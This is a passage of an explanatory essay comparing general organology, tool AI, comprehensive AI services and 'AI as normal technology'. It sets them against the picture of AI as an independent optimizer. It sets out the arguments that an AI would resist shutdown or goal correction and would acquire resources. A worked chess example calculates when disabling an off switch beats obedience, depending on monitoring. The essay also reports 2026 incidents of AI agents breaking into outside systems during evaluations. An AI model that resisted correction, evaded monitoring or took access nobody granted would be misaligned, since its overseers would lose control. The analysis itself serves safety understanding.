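# General organology, tool AI, comprehensive AI services and AI as normal technology compared

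## What it would mean for AI to become an independent optimizer

General organology, tool AI, comprehensive AI services and "AI as normal technology" are four accounts of what artificial intelligence (AI) is and how it may develop. A French philosopher, an American charity evaluator, an engineer and a pair of computer scientists proposed them between the early 2000s and 2025, for different readers and in different vocabularies. All four oppose the picture of advanced AI as a separate agent that pursues goals of its own and that people may be unable to stop. That picture has shaped much of the research on the dangers of AI, and the four accounts are hard to understand without it.

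The picture of AI as an independent optimizer draws heavily on economics. Drexler (2019) observed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of AI far more capable than people have typically treated the AI as the mind of a rational agent, an abstraction that theorists first developed as an idealized model of human decision makers.

### Agents, utility functions and optimizers

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, whoever set the goal. A program that buys shares whenever the price falls below a limit is a very simple agent. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an ideal agent tries to make that number as high as it can. Because outcomes are usually uncertain, the ideal agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers for the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.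 An optimizer is anything that searches a set of options for the one that scores best on some measure. It need not be an agent. For example, a program can search a million bridge designs, print the best one and stop.

A chess program might assign a utility of 1 to a win, ½ to a draw and 0 to a loss, then search the legal moves, estimate where each one leads, and play the move with the highest expected utility. A move with a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent chance of drawing has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. The program is an optimizer and, because it plays its own moves, also an agent. It is still harmless, because its only options are chess moves and its calculations include nothing beyond the board.

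Now suppose another system has the same utility function but can also take over other computers. This would let it search more deeply and raise its chances to 80 per cent for a win and 15 per cent for a draw. That option is worth 0.875, so the system takes over the computers before it plays. It does so with the same goal as the first system, because its options include actions outside the game and it can work out how they would affect its results.

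An independent optimizer is a system that selects actions to bring about an outcome across many situations, without human approval and despite attempts to correct it. The chess player that acquires computers is partway to being one, unlike an ordinary chess program, however well it plays.

An observer can fit a utility function to any set of actions, so having one in this weak sense proves little. Holden Karnofsky, the charity evaluator behind tool AI, made this point in a passage quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay critical of his view. A falling stone, for example, behaves as if it were maximizing its closeness to the ground. The fear of AI concerns systems that compare outcomes in the wider world and choose their actions accordingly.

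### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro also used chess to argue that such systems would be dangerous. In a paper on what he called the basic AI drives, he wrote that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care (Omohundro 2008). He gave the reasoning in two stages in a talk on the paper, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

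The argument begins with Omohundro's use of the expected utility theorem, a result from the foundations of economics. As he summarized it, an agent that does not behave as if it maximized expected utility will lose resources and gain nothing in return by its own standards. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. Markets and natural selection penalize only the inconsistencies that a competitor is currently exploiting, but a machine able to inspect and rewrite its own code could remove all of them in advance. Omohundro concluded that sufficiently powerful AI systems of almost any design would come to resemble the ideal agent of economics textbooks.

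He then asked what an ideal agent would do, whatever its goal. A chess robot that is turned off plays no more chess, so letting itself be turned off scores very low. Acquiring more space, time, energy and matter scores high because they help with nearly any project. Changing the goal itself scores low. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of an attempt to make the chess robot play checkers as well, which the robot would resist because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a system close to ruin that might agree to promote a marketer's products for payment because it would otherwise shut down and be unable to serve its old goals at all.

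"Drive" is an analogy here, and the argument doesn't assume that the machine has instincts or feelings. An article in Scientific American illustrates this with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to disable its off switch only because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. Omohundro later reduced each drive to a single conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources help, then the system should try to get more resources. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to prove theorems or cure a disease. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

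Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, joined this claim to another in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the orthogonality thesis, how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on which final goal it can have. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill does not determine which ends to pursue. The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not imply that developers will build brilliant machines with foolish goals. But if it is true, we cannot assume that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what people want and care about it. People who believe that reason alone can discover moral truths, and that discovering them motivates action, have grounds to reject the thesis.

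Together the two claims produce the fear of an AI that resists correction. By the orthogonality thesis, a highly capable system may have a goal that is slightly or badly wrong. By instrumental convergence, it would have the same reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal and acquire resources as a system with the right goal. Ordinary engineering depends on finding faults in use and fixing them. But correcting the goal would make the system less likely to achieve its current one, so it would resist the correction, and a more capable system would resist more effectively.

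In the chess example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the operators will switch the program off during the game, which counts as a loss. The value of playing on falls from 0.75 to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. A program that can disable the switch for certain will do so, because it then gets the full 0.75. But suppose the attempt succeeds only with probability *p*, and the operators shut the program down at once if they catch it. The attempt is then worth 0.75*p*, which is more than 0.675 only when *p* is above 0.9. Monitoring that keeps *p* below 0.9 therefore makes obedience the better choice even for a system with no loyalty to its operators, but this protection weakens as systems become more capable and *p* rises.

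A system would resist being shut down only if it represents the off switch, has an action that affects the switch, and has a goal about the world that a shutdown would frustrate. A chess program on a desktop computer meets none of these conditions. Omohundro expected barriers to fail as systems became more powerful, because an intelligent system would treat a barrier as another problem to solve. Drexler used the orthogonality thesis to argue against such worries. If any goal can go with any level of intelligence, then a highly intelligent system can have a small, bounded goal that gives it no reason to seize anything.

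### Loss of control

Research and policy documents call the feared result loss of control. A widely reported definition comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in August 2025. In September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, applies the term wherever people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment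 that allows the pursuit. The brief does not estimate how probable a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen, according to the panel's page for it, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

The definition describes a relation between people and a system but leaves open why people cannot stop the system. The brief drew an objection on this point within weeks. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, complained that the panel treated the break-in mainly as a failure to give a model the right aims, when it was also a failure of corporate oversight. In their view, talk of losing control makes a company's misconduct look like a technical mystery and pushes established liability rules aside. The complaint applies more to the panel's emphasis than to its definition, which can be met through a company's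 carelessness as easily as through a machine's cunning. The press release itself gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The dispute still bears on the four accounts, since they disagree about whether to watch the machine or the people and institutions around it.

### Four marks of independence

"Independent" can describe an AI system that acts without approval, pursues an aim its operators did not intend, keeps pursuing that aim despite correction, or gains means they did not grant it. Each of these properties comes in degrees, and a system can have one without the others.

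Acting without approval is the most common kind of independence. Automated trading programs place orders faster than anyone could review them, and firms have a commercial reason to avoid slowing them down for review. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that if a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost the company more than 400 million dollars in under an hour. Staff could not stop it in time, so the firm had arguably lost control of it during that period. But the software had no purpose that conflicted with its owners' and did not resist being stopped.

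Having an unintended aim is different from malfunctioning. The UN panel's brief, in passages that the news site Common Dreams quoted in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes a system that gives wrong answers through ignorance, misunderstanding or chance from one whose actions consistently work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. The brief adds, as a rough test, that greater competence tends to correct mistakes but makes the pursuit of a wrong goal more effective. In an example from Omohundro's talk, designers tell a chess robot to maximize the number in an internal register that counts its victories, and the robot can increase that number without playing chess. A system can also have an unintended aim without acting on the world at all. If developers train an AI adviser on its users' ratings, it may come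 to recommend whatever pleases them, even though a person still makes every decision.

A system can resist correction even if its aim was right to begin with. The robot that resists learning checkers is keeping the aim its makers gave it, which becomes a problem when they change their minds. A system with a bad aim that accepts correction is a nuisance, but its operators can repair it. Resistance to correction therefore matters more to the argument about independent optimizers than any single piece of bad behaviour.

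Whether an AI has gained means on its own depends on who granted them. A chess program has done so if it breaks into computers, but not if it rents them on an account its operators opened for that purpose. A case from 2026 shows that an AI can take means without holding on to them. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic, another large AI developer, disclosed that during cybersecurity evaluations mistakenly connected to the internet, one of its internal research models compromised accounts unrelated to the exercise and then backed off. Nobody had given the model that access, but it was carrying out a hacking task that people had set.

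An independent optimizer, by definition, acts without approval and resists correction. Its resistance is harmful when the system pursues an aim nobody intended, and hard to overcome when the system has means nobody granted it. The four accounts reject the picture of a single, highly capable system with all these properties.

### The four views

Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), a French philosopher of technology, developed general organology from the early 2000s, first in books on how the media and marketing industries capture attention and desire, and later in work on automation. General organology studies bodily and psychic organs, technical organs and social organizations together, because Stiegler thought none of them could be understood alone. In this view, a language model is an artificial organ of people and institutions, as writing and maps are.

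Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the idea of tool AI in a 2011 exchange with the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn and developed it in a 2012 essay. He was considering whether GiveWell should recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI. He thought the group had overlooked an obvious kind of system, one that works out options and displays them but leaves a person to act.

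K. Eric Drexler published his report on comprehensive AI services in 2019 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. It offers an alternative to the rational-agent model then common in studies of superintelligence. In Drexler's model, general intelligence is the combined capacity of many services that each deliver a bounded result, and some of these services develop new ones.

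Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argued against both utopian and catastrophic forecasts while governments were weighing policy for superintelligence. They propose treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which spread slowly and remain under human control.

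The four accounts come from continental philosophy, philanthropy, engineering and technology policy, and they rarely refer to one another. Each was written for a different debate, so "tool" or "control" may mean something different in each, and a forecast of what AI will become may appear next to advice about what people should build.

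## General organology: AI as an organ of people and institutions

General organology is the oldest of the four views. Stiegler based it on 1950s French philosophy about how machines relate to living bodies, and it does not use the rational agent of economics. In this view, an AI system is the same kind of thing as a flint tool, an alphabet or a calculator. People make it outside their bodies to do something their lives require, and it then changes how they live. The view covers many dangers, none of which depends on a machine turning against its makers.

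### Machines as organs of the human species

Since the seventeenth century, many physicians and philosophers have explained the living body as a machine, with the heart as a pump and the joints as hinges. In *Machine and Organism*, an essay from the early 1950s, the medically trained philosopher Georges Canguilhem (1992) reversed this and explained machines in terms of living organisms.

Causes alone can explain how a clock runs, since each wheel pushes the next, but explaining why the clock exists also requires a purpose, because somebody arranged the wheels to tell the time. Canguilhem concluded that anyone who models the body on a machine also assumes a builder with a purpose, usually without noticing; in Descartes, that builder is God. Living beings build machines to meet their needs, whereas machines do not build other machines, so Canguilhem thought it sounder to start from life and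 treat machines as organs of the human species. According to Times Higher Education's *He could handle cyborgs*, which describes the philosopher Ian Hacking's use of Canguilhem's essay, Canguilhem held that every organism acts on its surroundings with whatever devices it has, which for most species are parts of the body.

An organism builds, maintains, regulates and repairs itself, while a machine needs a mechanic to build it and someone to look after it. Canguilhem knew about the self-regulating devices of his day, but he argued that a regulator is another machine that people have attached to the first, so people are still needed, only less directly. He also thought machines had narrower purposes than organisms, because each part of a machine has a calculated function while a living organ can take on new ones. He cites an experiment in which the biologist Courrier moved a placenta from a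 pregnant rabbit's uterus into the abdominal cavity, where it attached itself to the intestine and the pregnancy came to term. By this standard, the ideal agent of economics, which ranks every outcome by one fixed rule, looks much more like a machine than a living thing.

A machine can be called an organ without copying a part of the body. The nineteenth-century writer Ernst Kapp held that tools prolong human limbs. Canguilhem accepted this for the hammer and the lever, but no limb corresponds to fire or the wheel. He wrote that calling machines organs seems legitimate "as long as a machine cannot construct itself" and as long as an organism is more than the sum of its parts. Machines that designed and built their successors without people would not meet the first condition.

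### The robot as a mythical being

Gilbert Simondon, another French philosopher on whom Stiegler drew, attacked the idea that a machine could be anybody's enemy. *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon* (Alombert, 2024) collects the main passages. In one, from a 1958 book, Simondon declares that the robot does not exist and is no more a machine than a statue is a living being. He observes that an educated person would never credit the figures in a painting with good or bad intentions, yet the same person talks of machines as if they had souls and threatened humanity.

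Simondon distinguished robots from automatons. A robot imitates a human being, so it needs a spectator who believes the illusion. An automaton performs a task without human direction, often by a method no person would choose. His example is a calculating machine at the Institut Blaise Pascal in Paris that worked in binary numbers, which human calculators would find exhausting to use. By these definitions, a chatbot that writes "I think" is a robot to its readers and an automaton in how it works.

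Simondon granted machines a limited autonomy, calling the technical being more than a tool and less than a slave. It is less than a slave because even an ignorant slave can revolt, which the best calculating machine cannot do. A malfunctioning machine may seem mad, but Simondon thought that revolt requires a change of goals. He argued that a machine able to adjust its own goal-seeking mechanisms while running would only get better at reaching the goal it already had. It measures the gap between goal and result and acts to shrink it, whereas a person can encounter something that makes them doubt the goal.

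This argument answers the fear that a machine will turn on people out of resentment, but it does little against the argument from instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot causes trouble because it never changes its goal. Simondon thought machines were bound to hold firmly to fixed goals, and a system that does so would have a reason to disable its off switch.

Machine learning poses a further difficulty, because Simondon assumed that an automaton doesn't change its structure as it takes in information. He distinguished *dressage*, the drilling that ties a machine more closely to one setting, from real learning, which opens a being to many settings. Language models fit neither description well. Developers adjust billions of a model's internal numbers to improve its score on a measure fixed in advance, which looks like drilling, but the resulting model can be used in a very wide range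 of settings.

### Three kinds of organ

Canguilhem related machines to the human species as a whole, and Stiegler later related them to particular societies. Sara Baranzoni, in *On Bodies and Organs*, traces Stiegler's word "organology" partly to Canguilhem and partly to musicology, where it means the study of instruments. A violin shows why the musical sense is useful. It makes no music without a player, who needs years to train hands and ear, and conservatories and orchestras settle what counts as playing it well.

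Stiegler (2020), in *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019*, described three levels that he called parallel but inseparable: the psychosomatic level of the organs of body and mind, the artefactual level of artificial organs, and the social level of institutions and corporations. A bodily organ always works together with artificial ones, and social organizations prescribe how. The artificial organs in turn shape those organizations. Stiegler meant general organology as common ground for every discipline.

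Stiegler called the process by which artificial organs arise exosomatization. He took the term from Alfred Lotka, a mathematician who worked on biology and in 1945 described an evolution that goes on outside the body. Other animals adapt mainly through changes in their bodies, but two or three million years ago human ancestors began to produce organs outside theirs. Stiegler described this as the continuation of life by means other than life. He relied on the palaeoanthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who held that the human hand stopped changing once it held a tool, while the tools went on evolving.

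Baranzoni describes an early hominid who finds a flint that someone else has chipped. The shape of the edge preserves the gestures of earlier hunters, so the finder can use their experience to plan the next hunt without having lived through it or inherited it genetically. Stiegler called such a memory, held in an object, a tertiary retention. The term adds a third kind to the two that Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, distinguished: what consciousness holds on to in the present moment, such as the note just heard in a melody, and what it later recalls.

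Besides arguing that people store their memories in things, Stiegler held that their inner life developed together with their tools rather than before them. He illustrated this with the Greek myth in which Epimetheus gives qualities to all the animals and forgets to keep any for humans, so his brother Prometheus has to steal fire for them. Stiegler took the myth to mean that there was never a complete human being who later acquired tools. This strong claim is hard to test, but the rest of his account needs only a weaker one, that people's present abilities depend on artefacts and institutions they inherit, which few would dispute. On either claim, humans and machines no longer look like two separate parties in a contest.

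### Writing as an organ that changes its user

Writing first moves a memory out of the body. Someone marks clay or papyrus, and the words remain when the speaker is absent or dead. Readers then take up the words, and what they take from them depends on what they already remember. Daniel Ross (2023), Stiegler's English translator, explains this in *Too Soon / Too Late* with the example of sound recording. A person who plays the same record twice has two different experiences, because the first hearing has changed the listener. Texts have the same effect. Readers select from each new page by criteria they got from earlier reading, so someone who reads a great deal comes to notice and expect different things than someone who doesn't.

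The change also reaches institutions. In *Technology and Media the Press of Sensations*, published in English after his death, Stiegler (2025) called linear writing a secular and political means of conserving, producing and spreading memory, and added that such a means is "not merely a means". Written law is an example. Citizens can compare the text with what an official does, which they could hardly do with a custom that only the official remembers. But they need schools to learn to read it, and the schools then reshape childhood.

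Writing also has a drawback, which Plato discussed in the *Phaedrus*. There Socrates calls writing a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both poison and remedy. A text preserves knowledge for its readers, which also lets them stop remembering it. Stiegler extended the word to all techniques. A technique's benefit and harm have the same source, so engineers cannot remove the harm and keep the benefit. A society can only develop practices that favour the remedy. For writing, these include teaching pupils to question a text as well as recite it.

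### Artificial intelligence as a stage in a long process

Stiegler applied this to AI in a lecture in Shanghai in November 2018. The published version (Stiegler, 2023) begins from the postulate that "all noetic intelligence is artificial", which it then makes plausible by tracing a history. The postulate is often shortened, less exactly, to the claim that human intelligence was always artificial. "Noetic" refers to the kind of thinking that makes art and knowledge, which Stiegler dated to about forty thousand years ago, the age of the cave painters. He allowed that animals have intelligence of another kind. He defined intelligence in general as accomplishing an aim, whether or not anything represents that aim consciously.

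Stiegler's history of technology runs from tools made by hand to artefacts that hold memory, and then to writing. Writing made possible instruments of observation and the calculating machines whose principles Leibniz worked out. Analogue recording followed, along with the film, radio and music industries. Each of these changed how people perceive, imagine and judge, and Stiegler saw AI as the latest stage of the same process. He thought the AI of 2018 was new because of its network. Platforms connected three and a half billion people, collected traces of their behaviour and used those traces to steer it. He thought this had little to do with what Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and the other founders of the field had envisaged.

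The lecture also discusses Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Stiegler sided with the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who objected that Bostrom places intelligence on a single line from small animals to geniuses, although species are intelligent in many ways that can't be ranked against each other. Kelly expected machines to add new kinds of intelligence. Stiegler replied that people had been adding them since the Palaeolithic. He called building machines that beat humans "the very goal of exosomatization", since nobody would bother to make a bow or a car that was slower than a person on foot. On this view, a system that surpasses people at some task adds to what people and their institutions can do. Narayanan and Kapoor reached the same idea separately.

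The bow shows that a tool can outperform people without becoming their rival. It answers less well the fear of an independent optimizer, because that fear concerns how a system selects its actions, and a bow does not choose its target. The long history of tools also does not settle whether something new has appeared. By Stiegler's own account, technics arose from life and both continued it and broke with it, so a later stage could break with what came before in the same way.

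In Shanghai, Stiegler recalled arguing in his book *Automatic Society* that algorithms enlarge the understanding out of all proportion. He took the term from Kant, for whom the understanding brings experience under concepts and rules, while reason deals with ends. In this scheme, an algorithm can apply rules faster than any person, but its ends come from outside it, and in the present economy the companies that run the platforms set them. Stiegler did not think this arrangement inevitable. He said the same algorithms could support deliberation if designers changed the data structures and the economy changed what it rewards.

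Large language models have reopened the question of what AI extends. Baranzoni (2024) doubts that "the mind" is a sufficient answer. A model stores a kind of memory, as a book does, but its responses also vary with what people put in. She leaves open whether people who use a model gain any power to act or only do certain tasks more efficiently, and whether the model generates new knowledge or recombines what already exists.

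### What goes wrong without a hostile agent

Stiegler argues in *For a Neganthropology* that technological change always produces stupidity, through a process he calls a "doubly epokhal redoubling", from the Greek *epokhē*, a suspension. A new technical system first suspends existing habits and rules. If things go well, people then develop the knowledge and institutions that suit it. Ross quotes a similar complaint Lotka made in 1945, that the development of the "adjustors" that should guide human action "has lagged so far behind".

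The web was Stiegler's main example, and his own hopes for it had failed. In *Noodiversity, technodiversity*, he recalled a period from roughly 1985 to 2005 when free software and then the web seemed to promise a new way of working based on shared knowledge. Smartphones and social networks ended that period, and a few platforms took central control. His association Ars Industrialis called the resulting mood "net blues". The Nanjing lectures add the example of financial markets, where automated real-time decisions bypass deliberation altogether. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 are a small example of this.

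The second problem is proletarianization. Marx used "proletariat" for workers with nothing to sell but their labour, while Stiegler defined proletarianization as the loss of knowledge. In the Nanjing lectures he described three stages. In the nineteenth century, machines took over the craftsman's knowledge of how to make things. In the twentieth, marketing and the mass media displaced the knowledge of how to live, which parents had passed to their children. His extreme example was television channels for infants. In the twenty-first, he thought, theoretical knowledge was under threat. His favourite example was "The End of Theory", an article by the journalist Chris Anderson. Stiegler considered its claim that correlations in big data make theories unnecessary a myth.

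In Baranzoni's reading of Stiegler, people lose some knowledge whenever they are paired with an artificial organ. If so, that loss alone does not count against AI, because it would count equally against the alphabet. Readers gave up reciting long works from memory, but they gained scholarship. The important question is whether people will gain something comparable from AI. Stiegler argued his case more through examples and concepts than through measurement.

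The idea adds to the usual discussion of losing control by showing how people could lose control of a system that doesn't resist them. Suppose a hospital relies on a diagnostic system for so long that none of its doctors can tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. The system accepts every correction and has no aim of its own, but the doctors can't reliably direct it because they no longer know what to correct. If the system acted autonomously, this would meet the UN panel's definition of loss of control.

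Stiegler's third theme was artificial stupidity. He said in Shanghai that natural intelligence can fail, and that failure ultimately means death. Only a being that thinks with artefacts can be stupid, since the artefacts may do its thinking badly or discourage it from thinking. One of his examples was software from IRCAM, a music research institute in Paris, that sang the Queen of the Night's aria from *The Magic Flute* with every note exactly right but was unbearable to hear. He also recalled that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, feared automation might produce a "fascist ant-state", in which people follow signals as ants follow chemical trails. Stiegler called the traces of online behaviour "digital pheromones".

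Stiegler grouped these worries under entropy, a term from physics for the tendency of energy to dissipate and order to break down. He also used it for the loss of diversity among species, languages and ways of thinking. He argued that systems that calculate what is most probable favour the typical over the exceptional, and that if everyone relies on them, the exceptional dies out. This argument about probability is worth taking seriously. The link to physics is looser, because the laws of thermodynamics do not by themselves make a culture uniform. His case is easier to assess by asking directly whether people's ideas and habits are converging.

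His remedy was to change how societies design and use these organs. He called for a new foundation for theoretical computer science that would give calculation a limited place and protect what it cannot capture. He also took part in an experiment in Plaine Commune, a group of towns in the northern suburbs of Paris, which was meant to connect the technology with a new local economy. He thought markets were the wrong body to set the rules, and he attacked transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings by technical means, as marketing that would leave the market as the only judge of which artificial organs people develop.

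On this view, the nearest thing to a runaway system is a company. Stiegler called a person with tools a simple exorganism and a group or institution a complex one. He called a planetary platform, which combines the two on an enormous scale, a hypercomplex exorganism. Such a platform can pursue revenue against the interests of the people who compose it, even if no machine inside it has a goal of its own. Tucker and colleagues made a similar complaint about the UN brief, that talk of misaligned machines hides misbehaving firms. But rules for using an organ presuppose that it does not interfere with the people who set them. Stiegler's successors have disagreed about whether that can be taken for granted.

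### Whether an organ can acquire agency

Kamila Kwapińska's *Technological Evolution and the Political Agency of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) works out what Stiegler's premises imply about AI's agency. The paper was prompted by policy documents from the Obama White House and the European Commission that describe AI as evolving. Agency is not Stiegler's main subject, so Kwapińska reconstructs his position from what he says about autonomy. On her reading, everyone is dependent, and a person becomes autonomous by taking up a dependence, on language or writing for example, with enough thought and care to make something of it.

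On Kwapińska's reading, this requires desire. Stiegler distinguished drives, which seek immediate satisfaction and leave a person dependent, from desire, which attaches to things that cannot be quantified, such as justice or a person one loves. Because AI works by calculation, it can imitate desire and provoke dependence, but it cannot give meaning to its own dependence. It also does not take part in dialogue as Stiegler understood it, which changes both speakers. He classed AI as organized inorganic matter, and Kwapińska infers that it can organize only through society. She summarizes general organology as granting AI influence but not agency.

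Kwapińska regards this as a defect. She draws her alternative from Friedrich Schelling, the German philosopher who around 1800 described nature as one self-producing organism. For Schelling, an organ is anything that helps make up that whole, and nature includes society and technology. Anything that maintains itself and affects the system around it has some degree of agency, even if it only struggles to preserve itself. AI would then have agency partly independent of people, though never completely independent, because every organ depends on the whole. Kwapińska does not think this makes AI a menace, and she insists that its designers remain legally responsible for it.

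Schelling's standard is very easy to meet, since his examples of a technical drive in nature include crystals. Finding that AI has agency in this sense therefore doesn't show whether it would ever work around the people in charge of it. Self-preservation in Schelling's sense also differs from Omohundro's, because a crystal has no goal that its destruction would prevent it from achieving.

Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology with whom Stiegler opened a written dialogue in 2020, gives a more concrete account. The old contrast between mechanism and organism assumed that a machine runs in a straight line from instruction to result. Hui thinks this stopped being true with cybernetics, because feedback lets a machine act on its own operation. A recursive machine uses the outcome of one step to modify the next, and can absorb accidents that its rules did not cover. According to Kwapińska's report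 of his argument, such a machine derives rules from facts, whereas older programs applied rules that people had written. Hui's book *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) describes a shift from organized inorganic matter, which is Stiegler's category, to organizing inorganic matter, meaning technical systems that arrange the surroundings in which people live. When ChatGPT appeared, Hui argued that it does more than match patterns and that a threshold had been crossed.

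Others in the same circle disagreed, and Ross compared their positions in a memorial lecture for Stiegler in August 2023. Catherine Malabou, a philosopher known for her work on brain plasticity, once thought that only brains were plastic. She now saw a creative element in machine learning, for instance in programs that find new moves in Go. Alombert and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo held that such systems are still just machines, which "do not learn or invent". They pointed out that ChatGPT answers the same request differently each time only because its programmers included a random element.

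The observation about randomness is correct as a matter of design, but it is a weak argument, because a chess program with no random element can still play a move that nobody has seen before. Alombert and Longo's account of learning, which they tie to the aims of a living being, is a better argument. Something counts as learned when it matters for how one lives, and nothing matters in that way to a program. New moves in Go do not refute this, because inventing a move does not give the program a new reason to play.

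Ross takes a position close to theirs and grounds it in Stiegler's early work. He distinguishes recursion, which machines perform, from what Stiegler called recurrence. Human memory is rewritten as it is read, so an old experience comes back with a different meaning, and the person may find that they had been waiting for something without knowing it. A computer receives data in a format fixed by its designers, whereas people partly produce what they receive. Ross therefore thinks that recurrence has very little, if anything, to do with the recursivity of machine learning, though he limits the claim to any "currently conceivable AI".

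Ross and Hui contradict each other less directly than it seems. Hui describes a way of operating, and Ross denies that a system operating that way has desire or can revise its purpose, so both could be right. An agent must operate in the way Hui describes, but it does not need desire or the ability to revise its purpose, because somebody else may set its goal. Ross's argument, like Simondon's, therefore gives no assurance about a machine that persistently pursues a goal it was given.

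Kwapińska found in Stiegler, and rejected, the claim that a technical organ organizes things only through society. This claim bears most directly on control. It fits systems that recommend films or draft letters, because their effects depend on people watching the films or signing and sending the letters. It is harder to defend for software that places orders or changes other programs without waiting for anyone, although people still built that software, pay for it and gave it access.

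## Tool AI: systems that advise and do not act

In general organology, whether AI affects the world only through people is a question about what a technical organ is. Karnofsky treated it as a choice for programmers. Software that works out the best action can either take it or show it to a person, and he thought the second kind was far safer and usually no harder to build.

### The exchange with Tallinn

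Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed tool AI in a telephone call on 10 May 2011 and in six weeks of emails. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call and doubted that the notions of friendly and unfriendly AI would fit what actually happened.

Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate how the world would respond to different actions should not simply report the result. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself had to be safe, since a powerful system might turn the planet into computing hardware to produce or test its answer. Karnofsky had a more modest system in mind, which he wrote as a two-line program. The first line applied a prediction function to some data and a hypothetical action, and the second printed the prediction.

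Karnofsky later expanded this into what he called the Google Maps AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as people across all kinds of intellectual work). The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule. It then goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, scores the outcome and keeps the action with the highest score. It ends by reporting that action, with predictions for different times and conditions. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could already do. He expected programmers to build it by working out how human prediction works and running the same method on better hardware.

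He wrote that such a machine would be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about the machine doing so, and therefore did not see tool AI as a remedy for misuse. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people impose checks and balances.

### Display or execute

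A year later, on 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) made the argument public in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, as one of three objections to the institute. The institute wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI a "Friendly" utility function, one reasonably in harmony with what people want. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results, and that an all-powerful agent would allow no trial run. He wanted an approach that left room for experiment.

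Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again, or ignore the advice. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick its user, because it is not designed to maximize anything that depends on the user taking the recommended road. He explained the difference between a tool and an agent by writing two sets of instructions with the same first step.

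| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | From the existing data, calculate which action would score highest on a chosen measure | Show the calculation clearly: the action, its likely intermediate effects, and other actions that score well |
| Agent | From the existing data, calculate which action would score highest on a chosen measure | Carry out the action |

Both systems are optimizers because they search for the highest score. The chess program described earlier becomes a tool if it prints its best move and the estimated chances of winning instead of playing the move. Karnofsky's own example was Watson, the IBM system that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson spoke its answers on the show, but it could instead list its top candidates with a score for each.

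The argument from separability follows from the table. If programmers can isolate the calculation as a distinct step, they can always have the program display the result instead of acting on it. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any. On this view, people should expect advanced AI to be a tool by default, and anyone who expects an agent has to explain why it would differ from existing software.

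Karnofsky acknowledged that some routes to AGI might rule out tool mode, such as copying a human brain into a computer without understanding it. But nobody could design a copied brain's utility function, so the institute's theory would be useless there too. The theory could matter only where programmers could deliberately write the system's goals but could not replace "execute" with "display", and he could not see what such a system would look like.

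He distinguished his proposal from an "oracle", an agent with goals of its own that people confine and question. A tool in his sense has no goals of its own, so it does not need to be confined. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people deliberately.

Critics had already raised several objections, and he answered three in the post. The first was that AGI would come from a program rewriting itself and would therefore be an agent. He replied that programmers could run a self-improvement process for a set number of rounds, then have it stop and deliver a new tool. The second was that a tool would have to act to gather data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and explain what more it would collect and why. The third was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He accepted that they might,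 but thought that anyone reckless enough to do so would not pause to apply a theory of friendliness, so the right response was security against such people.

### Connecting the adviser to something that acts

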